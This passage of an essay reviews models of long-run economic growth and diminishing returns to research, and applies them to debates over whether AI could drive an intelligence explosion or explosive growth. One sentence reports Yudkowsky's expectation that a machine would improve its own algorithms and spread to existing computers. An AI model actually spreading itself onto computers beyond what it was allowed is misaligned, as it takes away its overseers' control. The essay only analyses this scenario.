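In his replies to Drum and Kelly, Kurzweil suggested measuring instead how long communication technologies such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use, and plotting those times on an ordinary calendar axis. His book defines mass use as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. This rule is clear, but recent entries are still biased toward technologies that spread quickly. A technology introduced in 1995 can appear on a chart drawn in 2005 only if it reached mass use within ten years. A fair comparison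 would follow every technology introduced in a given year, including those that spread slowly or failed.

Patent records depend less on hindsight than lists of milestones do, because officials register each invention at the time. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of United States patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since then, with no limit date. Patents are a poor count of great transitions, because they vary enormously in importance and changes in the law affect how many people apply for them. Still, their steady exponential growth is a reason to doubt the hyperbolic growth found in records compiled with hindsight. Population and economic output avoid the choice of milestones altogether, since each has a unit that applies to every period, although the oldest figures are partly guesswork.

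## Economic growth over the long run, 1993–2026

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used estimates of world population going back to one million BCE to explain why population growth had accelerated. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone in it can use what each of them invents, because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

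The model has two parts. First, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to the number of people, N:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Here g is research productivity per person. Second, technology limits population. Output is AN^α, with α below 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. When technology improves, people have more to live on, and their numbers grow until income per head is back where it started. If land earns a third of output, α is 2/3, and doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

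dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α).

This is the population equation of 1960, with a feedback exponent p of 2, but now there is a reason for the exponent.

Population still accelerates if ideas become harder to build on. Kremer also used a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones,

dA/dt = gN^ψ A^φ,

where ψ measures how fast research output rises with the number of people and φ measures how much existing technology helps further invention. The growth rate of population is then proportional to N raised to the power ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ). Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that φ is 0 and ψ is 1. With α at 2/3, the power is 2/3 and p is 1.67, which still leads to a limit date. Each invention matters less in percentage terms, but every gain in technology supports a much larger gain in the number of inventors.

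### A million years of population

To test the model, Kremer compared the size of the population at 37 dates with its growth over the period that followed. He found that each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The table compares some of his figures with that line.

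| Period | Population at the start | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 million | 0.07% | under 0.01% |
| 1–200 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1100 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1700–1750 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.81% | 2.33% |

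The line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, but only 62 per cent when longer periods get more weight. It also fits poorly during several disasters. Population did not grow between 1200 and 1300, when the Mongols invaded China, or between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty coincided.

Another explanation is that technology accelerates by itself, regardless of population. For this alone to match the population record, φ would have to be about 4, so each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times higher. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

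He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

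| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

This evidence supports the general claim that larger populations innovate faster more strongly than it supports the exact equation. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of more than six, and to match the Old World, Kremer had to assume a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his population data. The comparison also covers only five regions, and the larger ones had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would have helped them regardless of how many inventors they had.

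### Separate growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) describes the acceleration as a series of growth modes rather than a smooth curve. Each mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. Hanson fitted three modes to estimates of world output over two million years, and added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

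| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | about 16 | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | at least 9.2 by 2000 | 140-fold |

His curve missed the estimates by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The closer fit favours the modes, but they also had at least twice as many adjustable constants as the hyperbola.

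The doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is a projection, equivalent to growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the difference by saying that the economy was still halfway through a slow transition from farming. Since then, world output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, so the economy has not moved toward the projected pace.

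If the next growth mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson widened the range to between a week and a month. He thinks only a replacement for human labour could have such an effect, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas farming, mining and energy each account for a small part of the economy. Factories could produce machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The machines would not have to become more intelligent than people, so this forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

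### How long the later modes would last

Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, a message to the Extropians' list, reposted an essay in which Hanson pointed out that if every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and doubles faster than the last, the transitions must come closer and closer together. Hanson left open whether there would be any more transitions.

Suppose there are further growth modes, each lasting nine doublings and 150 times as fast as the one before. If the economy doubles every two weeks in the next mode, the series goes as follows.

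| Mode after industry | Doubling time | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Second | 2.2 hours | 20 hours |
| Third | 54 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Fourth | 0.4 seconds | 3 seconds |

The interval ratio q is 1/150, so the modes after the next one last less than a day in total, and the limit date comes about 18 weeks after the next mode begins. If the economy doubled once a month in the next mode, the limit would still come only nine months after that mode began. This is the idea of transitions crowding toward one date, applied to economic output instead of historical milestones.

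The second of these modes is implausible, because an economy that doubles in 2.2 hours would have to build a second copy of every factory, power station and machine in that time. According to IEEE Spectrum, each past switch took much less time than one doubling of the old mode, so the economy would also have less than two weeks to reorganise. Hanson calls it "quite unreasonable" to expect an endless series of modes leading to infinite output. But he notes that even a slow next mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years. He thinks it very likely that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades after that.

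### What three modes can support

Three growth modes give only two speed-ups. If speed-ups are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the chance that the next falls outside the range of the first two is two in three. Counting the jump from brain growth to foraging as a third speed-up lowers the chance to one in two, but brain size and economic output are different quantities. Neither calculation bears on whether there will be another mode.

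The forecast also depends on how the modes are fitted. Hanson tried a second model, which adds four exponentials and fits almost as well. It gives possible doubling times for the next mode of about two and a half weeks to four years. Nine doublings of four years each would take 36 years instead of 18 weeks. The modes also don't determine when the next transition will come. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075.

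When Finney reposted the essay, he asked how a sudden new growth mode based on computers could be reconciled with Hanson's conclusions elsewhere. Hanson had concluded that the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that no single technology was likely to push it quickly into very fast growth. The essay contains a partial answer, which is that machines have so far mostly helped people, and the slow growth of the human population has limited the economy. If machines could do almost every job, that limit would disappear. This answer works only if those jobs include the ones that make new technology slow to absorb.

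### Chance, and the quality of ancient data

In 2020 David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a model of economic growth in which random shocks have lasting effects. A plague, for example, reduces output today, and the smaller economy then grows more slowly. Because the shocks are random, the model gives a range of possible futures with a probability for each. When Roodman fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE, the median date for infinite output was 2047.

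Roodman did not believe in infinite output, and his model failed to predict the slower growth of recent decades. In his account of the work, published by Open Philanthropy, he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks it is impossible to be sure whether the recent slowdown will be different.

When growth is steady, the predicted date of a limit keeps moving later. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the time left until the limit is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the current growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts p for the world economy between 1.5 and 1.75. With p at 1.5 and growth at 3 per cent a year, the limit is 67 years away. If growth is still 3 per cent ten years later, the limit is still 67 years away, so its predicted date is now a decade later. AI Impacts also found that the date depends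 on the historical period used. Data from the years 0 to 500 imply a limit between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 imply one around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 imply one late in the twentieth century.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubted that the ancient figures could support any such curve. He argued that population estimates for the distant past are little better than guesses. Most of the evidence for acceleration, he added, comes from the Industrial Revolution, so a single break between slow and fast growth would explain the record about as well as continuous feedback.

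The figures Kremer used support Garfinkel on both points. Population grew by about 0.08 per cent a year from 4000 BCE to the year 1, and by about 0.07 per cent a year from then until 1600, although the population was far larger in the second period. Kremer obtains a clear acceleration by starting in 10,000 BCE, which lowers the average for the earlier period to 0.04 per cent. If the true population in the year 1 was twice his figure of 170 million, it shrank over the next thousand years. Kremer's statistical tests show a break in 1800 if he leaves out the data after 1960, but not if he includes them.

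Estimates of ancient output are no better, because researchers calculate them from the same population figures. Brad DeLong, the economist who compiled most of the series that Hanson used, warns in *20 Century* that close agreement among estimates of ancient population does not make them correct. One estimate that disagrees puts the population in 5000 BCE at eight times the usual figure, which would move three doublings from farming to foraging, leaving farming with fewer than five and foraging with about twelve. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data for foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". The steady growth he describes among foragers is mostly a line between a few uncertain estimates. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited technological progress over tens of millennia, which could equally mean long periods of no growth with an occasional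 advance.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*. He defended using an explicit statistical model but conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than informal argument.

*A note on historical economic growth* says modern growth could be fast because growth accelerated continuously or because a fundamentally new growth mode began. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts about AI. If growth accelerated because of a feedback between people and ideas, restoring that feedback could make it accelerate again. If science, fossil fuels or something else produced a single break, another acceleration would need a new cause, and the past would give little reason to expect one.

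### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's simple model assumes that population responds instantly to better technology. In his full model, it responds only as fast as people can have children. Technology accelerates as the population grows, and eventually births cannot keep up, so income per head begins to rise. At first, higher incomes let more children survive. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Population growth then falls, which ends the acceleration, and the population never reaches a limit date.

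At the old rate of 0.52 percentage points per billion people, the world's population of 8.2 billion in 2024 would have been growing by 4.3 per cent a year, more than three times the actual average of the previous 25 years. Once population no longer responds to technology, the general research equation gives steady technological growth at ψ/(1 − φ) times the rate of population growth. With Kremer's estimates of 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ, technology grows by 2 per cent a year when population grows by 1 per cent. If population stopped growing, technological progress would gradually slow unless a larger share of people went into research.

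In a 2019 post, "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the history of economic growth to AI. Ideas had produced wealth, which led to more people, who produced more ideas. Around 1960 wealth stopped producing more people, and growth stopped accelerating. Alexander argued that AI could restore that link, because a society could buy machine researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated. Solomonoff's 1985 equations contain the same loop, but Alexander also connected it to the long-run record of growth.

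The general research equation shows what the new link would do. Let M be the number of machines, and suppose that they do all the production and all the research, while a fixed share of output pays for more of them. Then dM/dt is proportional to AM^α and dA/dt to M^ψ A^φ. Dividing the second by the first shows that A rises as a power of M. With Kremer's values and α at 2/3, that power is 0.96. Putting it back into the first equation gives

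dM/dt proportional to M^1.6.

The feedback exponent is lower than the 2 he found for people but still above 1, so growth again accelerates toward a limit at a finite date.

This result depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If ψ is 1, the exponent falls to 1 when φ is −2. Each doubling of technology then requires eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. The doubling also supports only eight times as many machines before the shortage of land stops further growth, so the two effects cancel out and there is no limit date. The calculation also assumes that machines can do every part of the work.

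Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a range of economic models. These models typically predict explosive growth when capital can replace labour very effectively, because more capital produces more output, which can be invested in more capital. Davidson also argues that we should take the possibility seriously even without the models. Growth has accelerated greatly over history, and since nobody fully understands why, we should not be certain that it will never do so again.

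### Tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in American statistics. He asked whether computing can replace the other things that people buy and firms use. People still need food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. If buyers switch readily to whatever becomes cheaper, the fastest-improving products take a growing share of spending and raise growth across the economy. If buyers do not switch readily, even free computing would eventually add little to growth.

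In Nordhaus's model of production, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with computing as computing gets cheaper. Growth accelerates if the elasticity stays above 1. With an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10 per cent a year, the growth rate of output exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Output grows double exponentially, so it stays finite at every date, even though Nordhaus calls the result a singularity. Wages in the example also rise rapidly, even as labour's share of income falls toward zero.

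Nordhaus proposed one test of consumer spending and six of production. These are the results of the first four.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods that get cheaper fastest | Failed: over 1929–2012 the share tended to fall |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Failed: no acceleration through 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed: up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
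| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | Failed: the decline did not speed up |

The rise in capital's share may have had little to do with computers, since some analysts attributed much of it to housing or measurement errors. Even if the rise continued at the same pace, the share would reach 80 per cent only around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at roughly that point. The other three tests concern the amount of capital per unit of output, the share of information technology in all capital, and wages. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of that version, counted five of the seven tests as failures, with the other two pointing to a singularity more than a century away.

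These results are good evidence that a gradual takeover by computing was not already under way, but both versions came out before the surge in AI investment that began in 2023. The projection to 2100 also assumes that trends continue at their recent pace, which a sudden transition would change. In the essay that Finney reposted, Hanson imagined a new mode that arrives as gradually as industry did. In its first year, the extra growth is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. World growth then goes from 8 per cent to 14, 50, 150 and 500 per cent in successive years. Nordhaus's five-year averages of productivity would show little of such a transition until it was well advanced.

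## Diminishing returns to research, 1995–2024

The main objection to a limit date is that improvements get harder to find. People make the easy ones first, so each later doubling takes more work, and machine researchers might have to run ever faster just to maintain the old pace. This prevents a limit date only if the work per doubling grows at least as fast as the researchers speed up. Economists have measured this growth in several fields, and for computer chips it has been much slower than the researchers' speedup would be.

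### Jones's equation

Kremer took his general research equation from Charles Jones, whose best-known account of it is "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth" (1995):

dA/dt = gN^ψ A^φ

A is technology, as before, but N now counts researchers instead of the whole population. Earlier models set both powers to 1. In those models, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year, so five times as many researchers should produce growth five times as fast. The United States had roughly five times as many scientists and engineers doing research in the late 1980s as in 1950, but its economy was growing no faster.

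The exponent ψ accounts for duplicated effort. If two laboratories race to the same discovery, the slower one adds little. With ψ at 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much.

The power φ represents how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries provide tools and ideas, which raises φ, but they also use up the easy problems, which lowers it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, while those that remain are deeper and shrewder.

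Let d be the work one doubling takes divided by the work the previous doubling took. If ψ is 1, d equals 2^(1 − φ). At φ = 1 every doubling takes the same work, at φ = 0 each takes twice as much as the last, and at φ = −2 each takes eight times as much.

### Chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. For each field, it divides the growth of some useful quantity, such as the density of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher pay does not look like more research.

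Transistor density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. By 2014, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or between 6 and 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in work on the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. They found a similar fall in medicine, measuring progress by the decline in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

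Thorstad cites other studies with similar findings. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent after inflation, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Each dollar therefore bought about half as much growth. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

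Percentage growth is the right measure here because a limit date depends on the time between doublings. If we instead count the transistors each researcher added, chip researchers became vastly more productive, since the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022.

### Difficulty against speed

Suppose the first doubling takes W years of work by researchers at ordinary speed, and so W years on the calendar. The second takes dW years of work, but the researchers now run s times as fast, so it lasts (d/s)W calendar years. The third takes d²W years of work at s² times the original speed. Each interval is d/s times as long as the one before, so the interval ratio is

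q = d/s.

There is a limit date if d is smaller than s.

Transistor density doubled 21.5 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. Since each doubling took two years, the work per doubling also rose 18-fold. The 21.5th root of 18 is about 1.14, so each doubling took 14 per cent more work than the last. If every doubling also made the researchers twice as fast, q would be 1.14/2, or 0.57, and the feedback exponent p in the growth equation would fall from 2 to about 1.8. With a first doubling of two years, the limit date would come after 4.7 years instead of 4. On these numbers, rising difficulty delays the limit date by eight months but does not remove it.

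To remove it, d would have to be at least 2. The work needed for a doubling would then have risen about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014. With only 18 times as much research, chips would have become about 90 times denser instead of the actual three million. Yudkowsky (2013) makes the same argument without the figures in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*: any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could not have achieved exponential growth. His colleague Carl Shulman pointed out that the chipmaker Intel does not employ 343 million people.

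Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same pace before and after machines became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that superintelligence would keep the trend going. That answer requires d to equal s at every step, so that difficulty rises exactly as fast as the ability to overcome it. This would be a remarkable coincidence, since d had been far below 2 for forty years.

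The yearly rates that economists usually quote can be misleading here. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in crops, but a crop yield that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double. If research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year over that time, each doubling is about six times as hard as the last (d is about 6). If difficulty in chips rose that much per doubling, each doubling would take three times as long as the last (an interval ratio of 3), even if machines doubled their speed each time.

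The chip figure is also an average over the past. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the rest think it has already ended. Transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push much more energy through them. Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty could jump at some point, but he doubts that this would happen just as machines take over the research, and he expects large gains before any such jump.

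### Faster researchers and more researchers

Bloom and colleagues counted researchers, but in the speed explosion the designers become faster. Speeding up researchers helps at least as much as increasing their number by the same factor, because some inventions depend on earlier ones. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody could have invented the jet engine at the same time as the internal combustion engine.

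Duplicated effort weakens the effect of adding machines, but it also lowers the estimate of how much harder the work became. If ψ is 0.5, the 18-fold rise in researchers raised speed only 4.2-fold, so d was about 1.07. Doubling the number of machines at each step then multiplies speed by 1.41, and q is 0.76. The table shows how the limit date changes when the first doubling takes two years.

| Assumptions | d | s | q | Limit date |
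|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rise in difficulty, machines twice as fast | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 years |
| Chip difficulty, no duplication, machines twice as fast | 1.14 | 2 | 0.57 | 4.7 years |
| Chip difficulty, ψ = 0.5, machines twice as fast | 1.07 | 2 | 0.53 | 4.3 years |
| Chip difficulty, ψ = 0.5, twice as many machines | 1.07 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 8.2 years |
| Chip difficulty, ψ = 0.1, twice as many machines | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 37 years |
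| Crop difficulty, machines twice as fast | 6 | 2 | 3 | none |

If ψ is above zero, duplication can delay the limit date by decades but cannot remove it, because ψ applies equally to people hired in the past and machines added in the future.

Yudkowsky suspects that ψ is very low for human science. He thinks that most fields have gained far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, and that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had many more scientists. Problems may get harder about as fast as universities hire, or each discovery may have to wait for the last. He leans toward a third explanation, that human institutions waste most of the added effort. Machines that could copy skills and share thoughts directly might avoid much of that waste.

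Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves over the Internet. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but still lost. The game is weak evidence about large groups because most of the voters were not strong players. Yudkowsky also learned afterwards that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion.

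The same uncertainty affects the best-known figure for a whole economy. The work of Bloom and colleagues implies that r, the returns to research, is about 0.32 for American productivity, so doubling all the research done so far raises productivity by about a third of a doubling. If ψ is 1, each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the last. In the earlier calculation with Kremer's equations, where machines do all the production and research, there was no limit date once that factor reached eight. With an r of 0.32, the feedback exponent is 0.99, just too low for a limit date.

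*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives a reason not to rely on that result. The estimate of 0.32 is reliable only if more research produced more growth, so that ψ is well above zero. Bloom and colleagues assume this, but their American data do not particularly support it. An exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that even a small error in r could change whether there is a limit date.

### Factories and experiments

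The formula q = d/s assumes that faster thinkers speed up every part of a doubling. But making a denser chip also takes machinery, materials, power and a factory that now costs billions of dollars. The factory's concrete would set no sooner if the chip's designers thought a thousand times faster. If any such step has a minimum duration, the intervals between doublings cannot shrink to zero.

The share of research time spent waiting varies by field. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where thinking is almost the only constraint, with astronomy and high-energy physics, where researchers schedule every minute on the telescope or accelerator. Doubling the speed of all astronomers, he writes, would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which he takes as a sign that most research is limited by people rather than equipment.

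A laboratory that is open eight hours a day can do at most three times as much work by staying open all night. After that, its researchers will need more equipment or faster equipment. Yudkowsky expects them to invest heavily in both, because the greatest gains would then be there, but he accepts that building equipment is slower than rewriting a program. He therefore no longer expects faster chips to drive an intelligence explosion. He thinks a machine would first improve its own algorithms and spread to existing computers, and would build new chip factories only after it had run out of other ways to improve.

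### Engineers with computers, and engineers inside them

Chip engineers already use the computers they help to create, but in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky conceded that this feedback barely speeds up progress in chips. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would cut the doubling time only from 18 months to about 17, and that computers ten years out of date would lengthen it to about 19. He thought that computing power was not what limited their research.

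At that pace, computers double in power nearly seven times in ten years, becoming about a hundred times more powerful. A speed-up from 18 months to 17 therefore amounts to less than 1 per cent per doubling, so s is about 1.01. With d at 1.14, q is 1.13. If human engineers had used better computers but hired no more colleagues, each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

A commenter who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, told Yudkowsky that his guess was wrong. Engineers use simulations to find the slowest paths in a circuit, and the quality of those simulations usually depends on the available computing power. The commenter estimated that computers from ten years ahead would let Intel complete its design cycles hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily the work relied on simulating physics. But the commenter assumed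 no speed-up in developing manufacturing methods, which set the number of transistors on a chip, because that work takes many physical experiments. Yudkowsky's guess may therefore be wrong about circuit design but roughly right about the density that Moore's law describes.

Yudkowsky compares Intel to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. The bond raises that person's income once, but their savings grow exponentially only if they reinvest the interest. Yudkowsky illustrates full reinvestment by imagining the engineers as software running on the chips they design, with their customers, robots and factories speeding up too. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster. In this scenario s is 2, and growth follows Moravec's equation, which has a limit date.

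Much faster engineers would soon end even a long stall if thinking could overcome it. An improvement that would take engineers at ordinary speed ten years to find would take engineers running 64 times as fast about eight weeks. But if those ten years consisted of waiting for a factory, the work would still take ten years.

Yudkowsky says the scenario is not remotely realistic, because it moves the whole economy into the computers at once and considers only faster minds, not better ones. Still, it shows that the change that matters is the move from human engineers with computers to engineers made of software. During that move, s rises from about 1.01 to 2 and passes d at some point.

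### Whether intelligence improves design

The corresponding question for an intelligence explosion is whether a more intelligent machine is proportionately better at designing its successor, as Chalmers proposed in his proportionality thesis. In support of the thesis, he suggested that a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 per cent. He wrote that even among people, a relatively small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer while an average person designed nothing important.

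Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so we cannot infer from it whether returns remain high after many rounds of improvement. He adds that being exceptional at designing machines, as Turing was, is not the same as being exceptionally intelligent. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have done what he did. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave Chalmers's thesis with almost no direct evidence.

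Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. The human cortex is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he thinks people get much more than four times the practical results from it. Evolution also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to have become drastically harder. He admits that much of the human advantage may come from speech, which lets people build on one another's knowledge and which a species can acquire only once. Natural selection did not become better at improving brains as brains improved, so this evidence bears on how hard it is to improve a mind but not on how much a better mind would help with that task.

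In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to the design effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further gain requires. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom argues that recalcitrance could stay low. If the first human-level machine were a simulated brain, for example, its makers could quickly simplify the simulation to make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that the first such improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason for them to continue, and notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to set in.

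Even if the proportionality thesis is true, the transitions do not approach a limit date unless the designs also come sooner. Yudkowsky illustrates the thesis with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Once the number exceeded 1, the reaction sustained itself, and its intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. The doubling time stayed the same because the wait between generations of neutrons did not shrink.

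### Chess ratings and logarithms

In a second post for CITP, Felten pointed out that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, exponentially more intelligence would bring only linear improvements in design. He modelled this by making intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence after time T is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

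Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line on the chart is not by itself evidence of diminishing returns. By Felten's definition, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, which gives odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again, and 400 points multiply them by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

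The reply also does not show that returns are constant, because neither rating points nor odds measure how quickly a designer finds the next improvement. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponentially more computing also brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Those fields do not use Elo ratings, so anyone making the same reply there must show separately that the measure is logarithmic. Thorstad also points out that hardware capacity has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years, and that few would say computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

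Progress also comes from better algorithms. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a chess rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better algorithms had added about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. A machine could therefore improve without waiting for new chips, but this doesn't answer Felten, who had already included better algorithms among the exponential inputs.

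Felten's model assumes that design ability rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, and that a designer of constant ability adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. Human chip designers added something closer to a fixed percentage. If we keep the logarithm but use a percentage, the equation becomes Kurzweil's dA/dt = kA log A, which has no limit date.

Adding the difficulty measured for chips changes the outcome again. Suppose computer speed A starts at 1 and initially doubles every two years, and the researchers' output is 1 + ln A. With d at 1.14, the percentage growth rate climbs to 2.3 times its starting value after six doublings, then declines, returning to its starting value after twenty. Those twenty doublings take about 24 years, compared with 40 at the original pace. Each doubling of speed adds the same amount to the researchers' output, but that amount is a shrinking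 share of the total. So s falls toward 1 while d stays at 1.14, and q eventually rises above 1.

A rise in difficulty like that of chips therefore rules out a limit date only if faster machines also bring weak returns. Felten thinks weak returns are very plausible, based on complexity theory, the study of how much more computing harder problems take, but says that we cannot know for sure. Yudkowsky would reply that a mind a million times faster could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and that we should hardly expect it to take another 18 months to develop its next computer.

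### What Thorstad's case establishes

Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. This is true, but the gains in speed also multiply. At the rate for chips, the twentieth doubling after the first takes about 15 times as much work as the first, while researchers who double their speed with each doubling are about a million times faster by then. Compounding difficulty doesn't prevent a limit date unless d is above s.

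His objection from bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The fixed remainder still allows that tenfold gain, but it rules out a limit date, which difficulty does not do if faster thinking can overcome it. Physical limits on computing also rule out infinite growth, but many doublings might happen in quick succession before growth reaches those limits.

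Thorstad also holds that sustained, very fast growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. His own figures show such growth for transistors, but the claim is still extraordinary for intelligence, which nobody has measured on such a scale. The working version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", whereas the published article calls them "undersupported". The later word fits his arguments better, because they show that the proponents have not established that s stays above d, but do not show that s falls below d. Economists had by then begun to estimate the returns to research on AI software, which can be improved without a new factory.

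## Models of AI improving AI, 2021–2026

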